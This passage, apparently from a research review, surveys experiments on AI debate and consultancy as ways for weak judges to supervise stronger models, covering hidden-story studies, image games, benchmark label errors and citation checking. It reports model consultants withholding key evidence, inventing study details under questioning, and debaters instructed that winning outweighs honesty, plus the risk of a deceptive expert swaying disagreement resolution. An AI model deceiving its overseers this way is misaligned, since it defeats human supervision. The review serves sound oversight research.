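Michael and colleagues thought the length of the debate mattered too, because a debater who may always face another reply has more reason not to lie. In a quarter of the debates that their judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round. Later results give this less support. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds, and that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues found that one round was as good as two.

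The debaters' skill is the hardest factor to isolate. Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments for their debaters, which Michael and colleagues did not attempt with GPT-4. But debate also beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first trial with human judges, which used the same kind of GPT-4 model without this selection. The two studies' results may differ because Khan and colleagues used better prompts, or by chance, since Michael and colleagues held few AI debates. The judge's access to the story and the choice of baseline seem to explain more of the disagreement than the debaters' ability does.

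### Exposing bad reasoning or finding the right passage

These successes are often taken as evidence that debate could help people supervise a system that reasons better than they do. That inference holds only if the opposition between the debaters made the judge more accurate, did so by exposing bad reasoning, and would do the same when the judge cannot follow the reasoning unaided.

Debate helped judges more than a single consultant did, but double consultancy, in which the two sides never read each other's work, gave most of the same benefit. On questions that Arnesen and colleagues classed as easy, judges scored 82.5% after debates and 82.2% after double consultancy. On the hard ones they scored 65.7% and 62.0%, so letting the two sides answer each other may help where the judge most needs it.

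The evidence mostly suggests that a rival debater helps by finding the passage the judge needs to see. Khan and colleagues reviewed the cases their human judges got wrong and found that in 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the matter. Of the 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. Michael and colleagues found the same weakness in consultancy, where 52% of errors involved evidence the consultant had withheld.

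In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debates produced better verdicts than consultancies, although debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and consultants revealed 5.8%. This rules out a simple version of the retrieval explanation, that two rivals show the judge more of the text than one expert does. The debaters may simply have picked more telling passages. Michael and colleagues also suggested that a judge can believe a claim without a quotation if an informed opponent has let it stand. The argument about bounty hunters could be settled that way if it went on long enough. This would be a benefit of debate itself, since a judge has no such reason to trust a lone consultant's unsupported claims.

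An experimenter could separate the effect of the quotations from the effect of the arguments by giving human judges only the quotations from a finished debate. If they did as well as judges who read the whole debate, the debaters would have helped only by finding relevant passages. The model judge that Khan and colleagues tested did better with only the quotations, but people may follow an argument better than that model could.

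Even if these experiments clearly showed that argument helps judges, it might not help judges who can't understand the evidence when they see it. The judges in these experiments could read as well as the debaters. A reader shown the decisive paragraph of a short story will usually understand it, but may not understand the decisive line of an unfamiliar proof. Julian Michael mentioned in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that researchers at DeepMind found no such benefit on tasks with no hidden text to quote.

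### A recent check with images

The image game can test the choice of evidence on its own, because its debaters uncover parts of a picture without commenting on them. A 2026 study reworked the game, dividing each image into 36 squares and showing the judge four. It used digits, clothing and small photographs, plus a version of each altered to remove the simplest statistical clues. It also added the missing comparison with a consultant, which named a class (such as "7" or "shirt") and uncovered the four squares that best supported it. In the debates, the opponent chose two of the four squares.

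The experimenters could adjust how strongly each program played. At full strength, it made the best move available. At lower strengths, it chose at random among its best few moves, a rule known as quantilization, and at the lowest it chose every square at random. The main measure was how often the program named the correct class, since a program will do so if that gains it the most.

Against a judge trained only on random squares, stronger consultants told the truth less often. Accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points between the weakest and the strongest consultant, depending on the images, because the consultant had learned which squares fooled the judge. Debate did much better, beating consultancy by 5 to 23 points at full strength, but it barely improved on having no strategy. At the lowest strength, the program in effect names the class that the judge favours on average over every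 possible set of four squares. On the original digits, this method was correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 95.3% for full-strength debate and 90.4% for full-strength consultancy. Across all six sets of images, debate's best result was never more than 2.9 points above this method's accuracy, and on four of them the margin was under one point.

With a single random set of squares, the judge recognised far fewer of the digits (60.6%). The 2018 experiment used that kind of baseline, which helps explain why its gains looked so large.

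In a second set of trials, the judge learned from the squares that the programs actually chose and also saw which class they had named. Debate then lost its advantage over consultancy, which scored 94.4% on the digits, compared with 94.1% for the best form of debate. It seems that the opponent had mainly been protecting a naive judge from selective evidence, and a judge that had learned to expect it no longer needed protection.

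This makes the retrieval explanation more plausible, because debate gained its whole advantage over consultancy without any arguments, but it does not show that the gains on stories arose in the same way. Averaging over random excerpts would probably fail on stories, because a random line rarely answers a question about the plot, whereas a random patch of a digit usually gives some information about the digit. The second judge also learned from correct labels, which a real supervisor would not have. Irving and colleagues had kept their judge fixed for that reason.

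### What a hidden text can stand for

If debate mainly helps a judge find the right passage, it could still be very useful. A language model has been trained on far more writing than any of its supervisors could read. Someone checking its answer about a rare drug interaction is much like a judge who has not read the story. A rival model that found the one trial contradicting the answer would be valuable even if it exposed no fallacy. Michael and colleagues defended their design on these grounds, arguing that a judge with no access to the text is closer to the supervisor of a highly knowledgeable system than a judge who can skim it.

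They were also encouraged by how little the judge needed to see, since 3.5% of a story of average length is less than a thousand characters. If a few short excerpts can also decide debates about much larger sources, a person could use debates to check answers drawn from a literature that nobody has time to read. These experiments were nowhere near that scale, as the judge could have read the entire source in under half an hour. Their judges also had no prior opinion about the characters in an obscure science-fiction story, while a supervisor may well have one about medicine or politics.

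The comparison with a hidden text fails when a system's knowledge is not written down. Khan and colleagues noted that a model may know things that it cannot easily cite and that no tool can easily verify. Michael and colleagues gave as examples an expert's trained intuition and a speaker's knowledge of a language, both built up from a great many cases. Two debaters could both have good grounds for disagreeing about whether a sentence sounds natural, but no passage to show the judge.

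## Questions the judge cannot answer even with all the evidence

A judge can have all the relevant evidence and still not know the answer. Someone who has never studied chemistry might read a whole chapter on a reaction and be unable to say which of two products it yields. In this situation, called capability asymmetry, the debaters and the judge see the same evidence, but the debaters reason better or know more. Experiments with this asymmetry come closer to the problem debate is meant to solve, but so far debate has done less well in them than in experiments that hide a story from the judge.

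### Why the judge should fail with everything in view

The worry behind such experiments is that AI systems will reason in ways their supervisors cannot follow, even with more documents. If a judge could reach the right answer alone after reading all the evidence, a debate would only save the judge some reading. To test whether debate helps with reasoning, an experimenter therefore needs a judge who gets the question wrong even with all the evidence and ample time to think.

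The hidden-story experiments do not meet this requirement, because people who could read the story answered about nine in ten questions correctly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues expected that, in the long run, people and superhuman systems would differ in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, among other things, and they wanted the gap in experiments to come from such abilities too. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, called hidden information a poor proxy for a gap in ability, since a sophisticated lie can fool even a knowledgeable judge.

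One objection is that saving time is useful, since many supervisors are limited more by time than by ability. Lack of time and lack of ability are also hard to separate. Many people who fail a question about genetics could answer it after a year of study, so "ample time" can only mean as much time as a real supervisor could spend. The objection justifies running experiments with hidden texts, but it gives no reason to expect their results to apply to arguments the judge cannot follow.

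A suitable judge cannot answer the question but can settle the small disputes it breaks into, since a judge who cannot follow any step of an argument gains nothing from hearing two of them. The prime-counting game that Irving and colleagues described suggests that this requirement can be met. Its judge could not count the primes but could test whether a single number was prime.

### Between needing no help and being beyond help

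One example is a sample question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, reproduced in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). It concerns a cancer that affects one person in 400 and occurs only in people who inherit a certain gene variant from both parents. What share of people carry the variant without being at risk of the cancer? The right answer is 38/400, and one of the wrong options is 19/400.

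Suppose debater B defends 19/400. B explains that the variant must make up 1/20 of all copies of the gene, because 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400. A carrier has one copy of the variant and one normal copy, so B calculates 1/20 × 19/20 = 19/400. Debater A accepts this but replies that B has counted only the carriers who got the variant from their mothers. An equal number got it from their fathers, so the total is 38/400. A judge who knows no genetics and could not have set up the calculation can see that A is right.

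Suitable judges fall between a geneticist, who would not have needed the debate, and someone who cannot multiply fractions, who could only have guessed. This range also depends on the debaters, because a good debater can narrow a dispute to a step that a weaker judge can check.

To find the upper end of the range, an experimenter gives the judge all the evidence and keeps adding time until the score stops rising. If the judge is then as accurate as the debaters, a debate can't improve its answers. The experimenter should measure the judge's accuracy both at answering from scratch and at checking a strong model's answer, because the two can differ widely. In an experiment described below, Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself but was fairly good at telling whether a stronger model's solution was correct.

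To test the lower end, the experimenter shows the judge one objection at a time, some sound and some bogus but equally fluent, and counts how often the judge identifies them correctly. A judge who does no better than chance cannot be following the argument. Such a judge might still score well by trusting a debater who happens to be honest, but would have no protection against a dishonest one.

A simpler check is to keep the debaters fixed and vary the judge, as Carro et al. and Kenton, Siegel et al. both did. If debate is useful only within a certain range of judge ability, it should help most when the judge is somewhere in the middle.

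### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks, turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and one wrong one, and had two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate for three rounds. Three of the tasks hid an article from the judge. Five hid nothing and covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, college subjects and GPQA. The ninth had images that the judge and debaters could all see. GPQA questions were also used in one of the hidden-article tasks, with an article that explained the answer.

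On the five tasks with nothing hidden and no images, judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy. Debate did much less well when compared with judges answering alone. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037), and for Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). With images, debate again made no significant difference.

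Kenton, Siegel and colleagues thought Gemma was too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger debater to learn from. They therefore gave most weight to the two judges in between, whom debate helped slightly or not at all. This fits the idea that debate helps only judges within a certain range of ability, but four judges are too few to establish it. Even if debate made no difference to any judge, at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value of 0.037 or lower about one time in seven.

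The judges may also have lacked practice. Developers tune models to answer questions and choose tuning methods by their results on question-answering tests, but few models have ever judged a debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggested that with a little training in judging, judges might be more accurate after reading a debate than when answering alone. When they asked judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, accuracy stayed the same or fell, perhaps because a weak judge's own reasoning replaced the better reasoning it had just read.

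The results look better for debate when the strong model chooses its side. Judges noticed the model's wrong choices far more often in debate than in open consultancy, but believed its correct choices somewhat less often. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, these effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy. A developer using verdicts to train a model should still prefer debate, because the judge is less likely to reward the model's existing mistakes.

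Stronger debaters made little difference on these tasks, unlike on the hidden stories. *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* likewise found that judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters when the debaters had extra information, but not when their only advantage was better reasoning. The judges also seemed to favour debaters like themselves; GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo debaters.

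### An early null result

Each of these questions came with one correct answer and one wrong one. Elasky and Nakasako instead let models write their own programs and puzzle solutions, so both solutions could be wrong. When both were, judges were especially likely to accept a wrong solution after a debate. The study paired GPT-5 mini as debater with GPT-5 nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B as debater with Qwen3-4B as judge. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the judge was less accurate after debate than after consultancy. Accuracy was about equal in four and higher after debate in one.

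Elasky and Nakasako's most worrying finding is that when a debate changed the judge's verdict, it usually made it worse. Compared with showing the judge only the two solutions, adding a pair of independent consultancies changed 4.6% of verdicts. Adding a debate changed 21%, and 76% of the changes from debate were for the worse. They concluded that the judge's ability was the bottleneck, because more arguments only give a judge who cannot tell a convincing argument from a correct one more chances to go wrong.

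The programming tasks left little for debate to improve, since both of GPT-5 mini's solutions were already correct 82% of the time, compared with 44% on the puzzles. Debate's only win came on the puzzles, when each debater drafted four speeches and gave the best one. The judge's accuracy was then 80.1% after debate and 75.0% after consultancy. With a single draft, debate was behind, at 72.6% to 78.0%. One win in 16 could be luck, but that is less likely because selecting speeches helped debate more than consultancy on the puzzles in both model families.

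### When a critic's objection is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues then tested proposer-critic debate with stronger models, using 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, and decided whether the solution was correct.

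The results below include scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an expanded account that the same team posted in June 2026. The last two columns give macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0.766 | 0.906 |
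| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate helped three of the five judges, beating consultancy by 14 to 16 points. When the judge got simpler instructions, consultancy worked better and the larger Qwen pair's gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues gave the range as 7 to 16. For the other two judges, the experiment could rule out gains larger than about three to five points, but not smaller ones.

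In the three successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions after debate than after consultancy, and rejected about as many correct ones. The critics supplied something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail or a grid that broke the proposed rule. Opus 4.5 instead tended to reject correct solutions when it saw only the solution, and hearing the critic made it accept 33 percentage points more of them.

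Elasky and colleagues proposed two conditions for debate to help: the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. A gap in problem-solving ability is not enough. On the programming problems, the smaller Qwen pair had a wider gap than the larger pair but gained nothing, because its critic was less than one point better than the judge at classifying solutions. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge.

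The researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether judges had worked through the problem themselves. In the successful pairs, judges did so in 78–100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after consultancy, but in only 31% after a debate and 16% when it saw just the critic's opening. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, also did so less often once a critic had spoken. The margin of error for each rate is roughly 10 to 13 points, which is too small to explain the drop for gpt-oss.

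These results cannot show that both conditions matter. The two unsuccessful pairs met neither condition, and a critic no better than the judge could not have helped much however carefully the judge checked. An experimenter could test whether checking matters in its own right by pairing a much better critic with a judge who only summarises. The condition about the critic also nearly restates the result. In the successful pairs, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic, so the gain had to be roughly the critic's lead over the judge.

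Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that five pairs can establish little, and described the critic's lead as a hypothesis that fits their data. Both puzzle pairs, which used the most capable models, succeeded, but only one of the three programming pairs did. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the critic's lead, the kind of task and the models' general ability. Each judge also came from the same developer as its debater, and such models may share blind spots.

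Replacing the judge with a stronger one gave the clearest evidence that the usable range of judge strength has an upper limit. When Qwen3.5-122B judged speeches by copies of itself, its macro-F1 after consultancy was 0.805, up from 0.692 for the smaller judge. Its score after debate was 0.837, almost the same as the smaller judge's. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could already find most of the errors on its own.

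The June account added mathematics, where debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs on olympiad-style problems. But consultancy was a weak baseline there, because the consultant's explanations often persuaded the judge to agree. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy, 0.746 after debate and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. For that judge, debate beat consultancy only because consultancy lowered its score. Debate did improve on the solution alone for the larger Qwen pair, with scores of 0.690 and 0.641 respectively.

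A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections under the post. One was that macro-F1 can favour debate just because a judge accepts and rejects in more even proportions after hearing both sides. Elasky and colleagues responded by calculating what random judges with the same acceptance rates would have scored on the larger Qwen pair's programming problems. The random judges' scores differed by about one point, while the observed gain was 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose in all three successful pairs, though by less, with gains of 7.6 points on code and about 11 on the puzzles.

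The other objection was that a critic who is free to agree is part of a grading tool, and that research on supervision should test debaters who are trying to beat each other. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial and said they wanted to study both kinds under training. The objection is serious because the judges followed the critic so closely. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must be because the critic tended to make mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues still suspected that their judges were mostly rubber-stamping. The high rates of checking do not rule this out, since they cover only correct verdicts.

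A judge who trusts a better critic will be more accurate as long as the critic is honest. The critics in this experiment had no reason to be dishonest, so the result shows that a good second opinion improves a weak judge's verdicts when the critic hides nothing. Whether the judge could resist a critic who wanted to mislead is still unknown.

### Letting the experts concede

Jiang and colleagues gave weak judges even harder questions. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). HLE has 2,500 questions meant to be at the limit of AI ability. Jiang and colleagues used two pairs of strong models as experts, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They asked both models in a pair each question separately and kept the 620 cases in which exactly one was right.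 The judges were two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

In the debates, each expert had to defend its original answer for up to five turns. Jiang and colleagues compared this with what they call disagreement resolution, in which the experts try to find the truth together. At each turn, both look for the point their disagreement depends on, reconsider, and either keep their answer or adopt the other's. The judge reads the exchange once the experts agree or run out of turns.

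On average, judges were right 19.6% of the time alone, 49.2% after debate, 57.0% after double consultancy and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. Judges therefore could not answer most of these questions alone. Every debate showed the judge two answers, one of them correct, so choosing at random would have scored 50%. Debate helped by narrowing the options, but on average it gave judges no measurable help in choosing between them.

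The average combines two different results. On GPQA, GPT-4o mini scored 63.9% and 69.2% after debates between the two pairs, well above the 50% expected from guessing. On HLE, the four combinations of judges and experts scored between 32.6% and 44.3%, which suggests that debates on the hardest questions led the judges towards the wrong answer. These results are roughly what we would expect if GPQA were within GPT-4o mini's usable range and HLE beyond it.

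Jiang and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for their method. Let *q* be the probability that the judge picks the right answer when the experts still disagree. They assume that *q* is one half for a judge with no ability and never falls as ability rises. In a debate the experts always disagree, so the judge's accuracy is about *q*, which for a weak judge is close to one half. If the experts may concede, then approximately:

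accuracy = P(both settle on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × *q*

When the experts nearly always reach agreement, the judge's ability hardly matters. This argument is sound given its assumptions, but the results on HLE cast doubt on the assumption that *q* starts at one half and never falls. If that were true, a judge would do at least as well as a coin toss, but these judges did worse. The assumption could still hold if they often chose an answer that neither expert had given.

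In the experiment, the experts reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o mini then accepted the agreed answer in at least 99.5% of cases, so the judge rarely affected the outcome. Always believing the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the full procedure. That would require knowing which model was stronger, but the comparison shows that the method's accuracy came from the experts.

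This would be dangerous if the experts were dishonest. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would make debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable. They did not test that claim, and there is reason to doubt it. Debate gives an opponent an incentive to expose a lie, whereas a deceptive model in disagreement resolution would only need to persuade its partner to concede, and the judge would then accept the result. The method may be a good way for honest models to pool what they know, but the 62.1% is not evidence that a weak judge can supervise a model it has reason to distrust.

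The ranking also reversed with stronger judges. With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that capable judges can learn something from opposing arguments that weak judges cannot.

### Finding questions with trustworthy answers

The test needs questions that experts can answer and the judge cannot, along with a correct answer key. Ideally, current models should not have solved the question set. If they have, a model that chooses its own side will almost always be right, leaving few natural errors for the judge to catch. A recent model serving as judge may also know the answers already.

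By late 2026, GPQA met the first two requirements for human judges but no longer challenged the best models. According to the benchmark directory LabIndex, experts in the relevant field score 65% and skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access score 34%, while guessing would score 25%. Most researchers use GPQA's "Diamond" subset, which consists of 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly but at most one of three non-experts did. Vals AI stopped running Diamond on new models because the top scores had reached 95%, and OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, for a model released in September 2026, lists a score of 96.0%. LabIndex cites an estimate that 5–10% of the questions are invalid, so the best models have probably answered nearly all the valid questions correctly.

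Jiang and colleagues cited a best score of 63.56% on SuperGPQA, by Gemini 2.5 Pro in late 2025. That is probably out of date, since newer models have beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on GPQA Diamond by almost 15 points. They also reported that frontier models scored 20–40% on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI now lists 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 with tools, and Artificial Analysis lists 55.5% on its leaderboard for the earlier Claude Fable 5.

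Models still have room to improve on HLE, but its answer key is unreliable. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a systematic review in which experts confirmed 668 of the original 2,500 questions as they stood and certified another 1,143 only after revising them, leaving about 690 in neither group. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

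Errors like these make a good method look worse than it is. Suppose that a share *e* of questions have the wrong one of two answers marked as correct, and the judge's true accuracy is *a*. The measured accuracy is then:

*a* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × *e*

If a fraction *e* of the reference answers is wrong, the measured difference between two methods is the real difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. For example, if 16% are wrong, a real advantage of 10 points will look like 6.8.

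Selecting hard questions makes wrong answer keys more common. Suppose ten of 100 questions have a wrong key, and a model gives the true answer to those ten and to 95% of the rest. It will appear to fail on about 14 or 15 questions, but ten of those will be errors in the key. An experimenter who keeps only the questions that the best models appear to get wrong would therefore end up with mostly wrong keys. Keeping only the questions on which two experts disagree, as Jiang and colleagues did, could have a similar but milder effect. Some of the judges who seemed misled on HLE may have been right.

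Programming problems can be marked wrongly even though a computer runs the tests, because somebody has to write the tests. Elasky and Nakasako found that 171 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a well-known coding set, had broken tests and that 208 had ambiguous instructions. Repairing the set raised the accuracy of their judges' verdicts by 20 to 25 percentage points, a larger gain than debate showed over consultancy for any pair of models in the later study. Debates had helped to expose the faults, because models arguing over a solution were often reading an unclear instruction in different ways. The later study also dropped Omni-MATH and the coding set APPS for poor labels, and four other sets because the models had already solved them.

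Two sets have reliable answers but present other difficulties. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of them. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. Epoch AI also keeps all but twelve of the 338 problems private, so outsiders cannot readily hold debates about them. ARC-AGI-2 has exact answers, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each task, so the puzzles can test a weak model as judge but not a person. GPT-6 Astra scores 95.0% on them.

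Some specialist science question sets remain difficult. The same model scored 37.1% on GeneBench Pro and 60.3% on LifeSciBench. Low scores alone do not make these sets suitable for testing debate, because early scores on HLE were low partly due to errors in the answer key. Experts would first need to check the answers, and the experimenter would need to confirm that a non-expert can follow at least some of the reasoning.

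A question set that the best models have solved can still be used if the judge is weak enough. In Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, GPT-3.5 scored 30.6% and GPT-4o mini scored 44.2%, some 50 to 65 points behind the best models. Human non-experts would be even better judges, because they stand in for the supervisors that debate is supposed to help. The experimenter would have to assign one debater the wrong answer, since today's best models rarely choose it. The experimenter would also have to measure the judges' unaided accuracy again. The Diamond questions were selected because a few particular non-experts had missed them, so a new group would probably do somewhat better.

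## Whether judges should check what debaters cite

Judges in the hidden-story experiments relied heavily on quotations, and software guaranteed that the quotations were real. A debate about medicine or public policy usually has no such guarantee. A debater can cite a paper that doesn't exist, or a real paper that doesn't support the point, and a judge who reads only the debate may never find out. Letting the judge check citations could help, but a citation can be wrong in several ways, and some checks nearly give the judge the answer.

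### Four kinds of check

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a weedkiller harms honeybees. The debater defending the weedkiller quotes a field study: "we found no effect on colony survival". The judge might want to know four things about this citation:

- Existence: does the study exist, and does it contain these words?
- Context: do the words mean in the study what the debater uses them to show?
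- Reliability: is the study a trustworthy source on this question?
- Truth: is the weedkiller in fact harmless to bees?

The full sentence might read, "After two weeks we found no effect on colony survival, but by week ten half of the treated colonies had died." The quotation would pass an existence check because its words appear in the source, but the judge would believe the opposite of what the researchers found.

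The checks can conflict in other ways. A debater may invent a quotation to support a true claim, or quote fairly from a careful study whose result was a fluke. Someone who knows nothing about bees can usually read the study and tell whether a quotation is real and in context, but judging the study's reliability takes some knowledge of the field. Whether the claim is true is often the question under debate, and a judge who could check that would have little need for debaters.

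### How two experiments certified quotations

The software that Khan and colleagues used checks only existence. It works as follows:

1. The debater puts each quotation between markers, as its instructions require.
2. The software strips the punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story.
3. It searches the story for exactly that string of words.
4. If it finds the string, it labels the quotation verified, and if not, unverified. It ignores any quotation that the debater left unmarked.
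5. The judge reads the argument with these labels, under instructions to trust only verified quotations. The debaters see the labels too, from the next round on.

Ignoring punctuation keeps a stray comma from invalidating an honest quotation, but it also lets debaters change a quotation's meaning. If a character in the story asks "The captain is dead?", a debater could quote "The captain is dead." and receive the verified label. An honest debater who shortens a long sentence with an ellipsis would get the unverified label, because the remaining words aren't consecutive in the story.

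The labels helped only if the judge heeded them, and Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. The labels may still have discouraged debaters from inventing quotations. The software labelled the quotations in each draft of an argument before another model picked the most persuasive draft, and debaters whose arguments were selected this way used more verified quotations on average. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the models, also invented fewer quotations than the weaker ones, though it may simply have been better at copying text.

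Michael and colleagues certified quotations differently. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and the judge saw certified quotations highlighted in yellow. A side panel listed all the quotations so far in story order. The order gave the judge a little context, since a threat means something different before a murder than after it. The quotation limit was deliberate, because without it the debaters could eventually have revealed the whole story, and the judge would have known as much as they did.

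In both experiments, the opponent had to supply any further context. In the weedkiller debate, the opponent would quote the rest of the sentence, and the software would verify that quote too. A lone consultant has no opponent, and the consultants who hid key evidence from the judge could have done so using only genuine quotations.

Neither experiment measured the effect of certification. Khan and colleagues tested debates without quotations, but these differ from debates with unchecked quotations, where a debater can invent the decisive line.

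### Disputed claims with sources the judge could not read

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on disputed facts instead of stories. Their judges assessed 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. The correct answers came from an existing dataset, whose makers had checked the claims against journal articles.

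The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then either followed three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single copy that argued for a randomly assigned side. Judges could also question the debaters. After the session, the judges answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

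For each claim, the researchers collected web pages supporting the true version and pages of misinformation supporting the false one. GPT-4o expanded the short extracts from the search results into longer texts. The debaters and consultants drew on these texts and could attach a web address to what they cited. They were told that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty".

The judges had to decide from the arguments alone, without access to the sources. Some of the model judges in a companion experiment were instructed to count evidence as "verified" if a highlighted phrase came with a web address. This is weaker than the existence check in the story experiments, because a debater can put any phrase next to any address.

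| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its final advantage over consultancy was much larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points), but only because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy and raised sceptics'. The advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither was the difference between the groups (p = 0.13). Prior beliefs made little difference to judges' initial accuracy, perhaps because general views about the pandemic don't help much with a specific claim about antibodies or aerosols.

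Consultancy made judges less accurate when consultants defended false answers. The published counts imply that judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and in 37% when the consultant was wrong. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence in their answers.

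Part of debate's advantage may come from the choice of judges. The consultancies came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were about as accurate before the debates as the full group had been before the consultancies, so they probably didn't know more about COVID-19. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had more practice.

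In the companion experiment, GPT-4o judged the debates and was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people were. It was right 78.5% of the time when it played a particular human judge, using a description of that person's background and beliefs that the debaters also knew.

One of the consultancies with a model judge shows how little questioning achieves when the judge cannot check the answers. The consultant had to argue against a true claim, that men were less likely than women to take precautions against the virus. It cited a study in a psychology journal and a survey, but gave no web address for either. The judge sensibly asked about sample sizes and dates, and the consultant replied that the study had over 2,000 participants and the survey over 3,000 respondents, both from 2020. When the judge asked about confounding factors, the consultant said that the researchers had dealt with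 them. The judge wrongly decided that the claim was false. If the studies were invented, the judge's questions had only led the consultant to invent more details about them.

In another case, opening the sources might not have helped. The claim was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women once exposed to the virus, and the dataset labelled it false. One debater cited a study in which 43% of male donors had enough antibodies for a trial, compared with 29% of female donors. The opponent replied that men's levels fall faster, but conceded that they may start higher. A sceptical judge who had first answered "false" with 53% confidence switched to "true" with 78%. If the cited pages contained these figures, reading them would have made the judge surer of an answer that counted as wrong. The label itself looks debatable, and checking the debaters' citations would not fix that.

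Rahman and colleagues argued that their design resembles real life, where people often assess AI-generated arguments without the primary sources. Readers can usually open a source, though, if they have its web address. The results show that debate can help people who don't check sources, but not how much better those people would have done by checking.

### How often models' citations hold up

Studies of cited answers outside debate suggest that judges who checked citations would often find errors. Fabricated references were once very common. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Many of the fabricated references combined real authors' names with made-up titles, which makes them hard to spot by eye.

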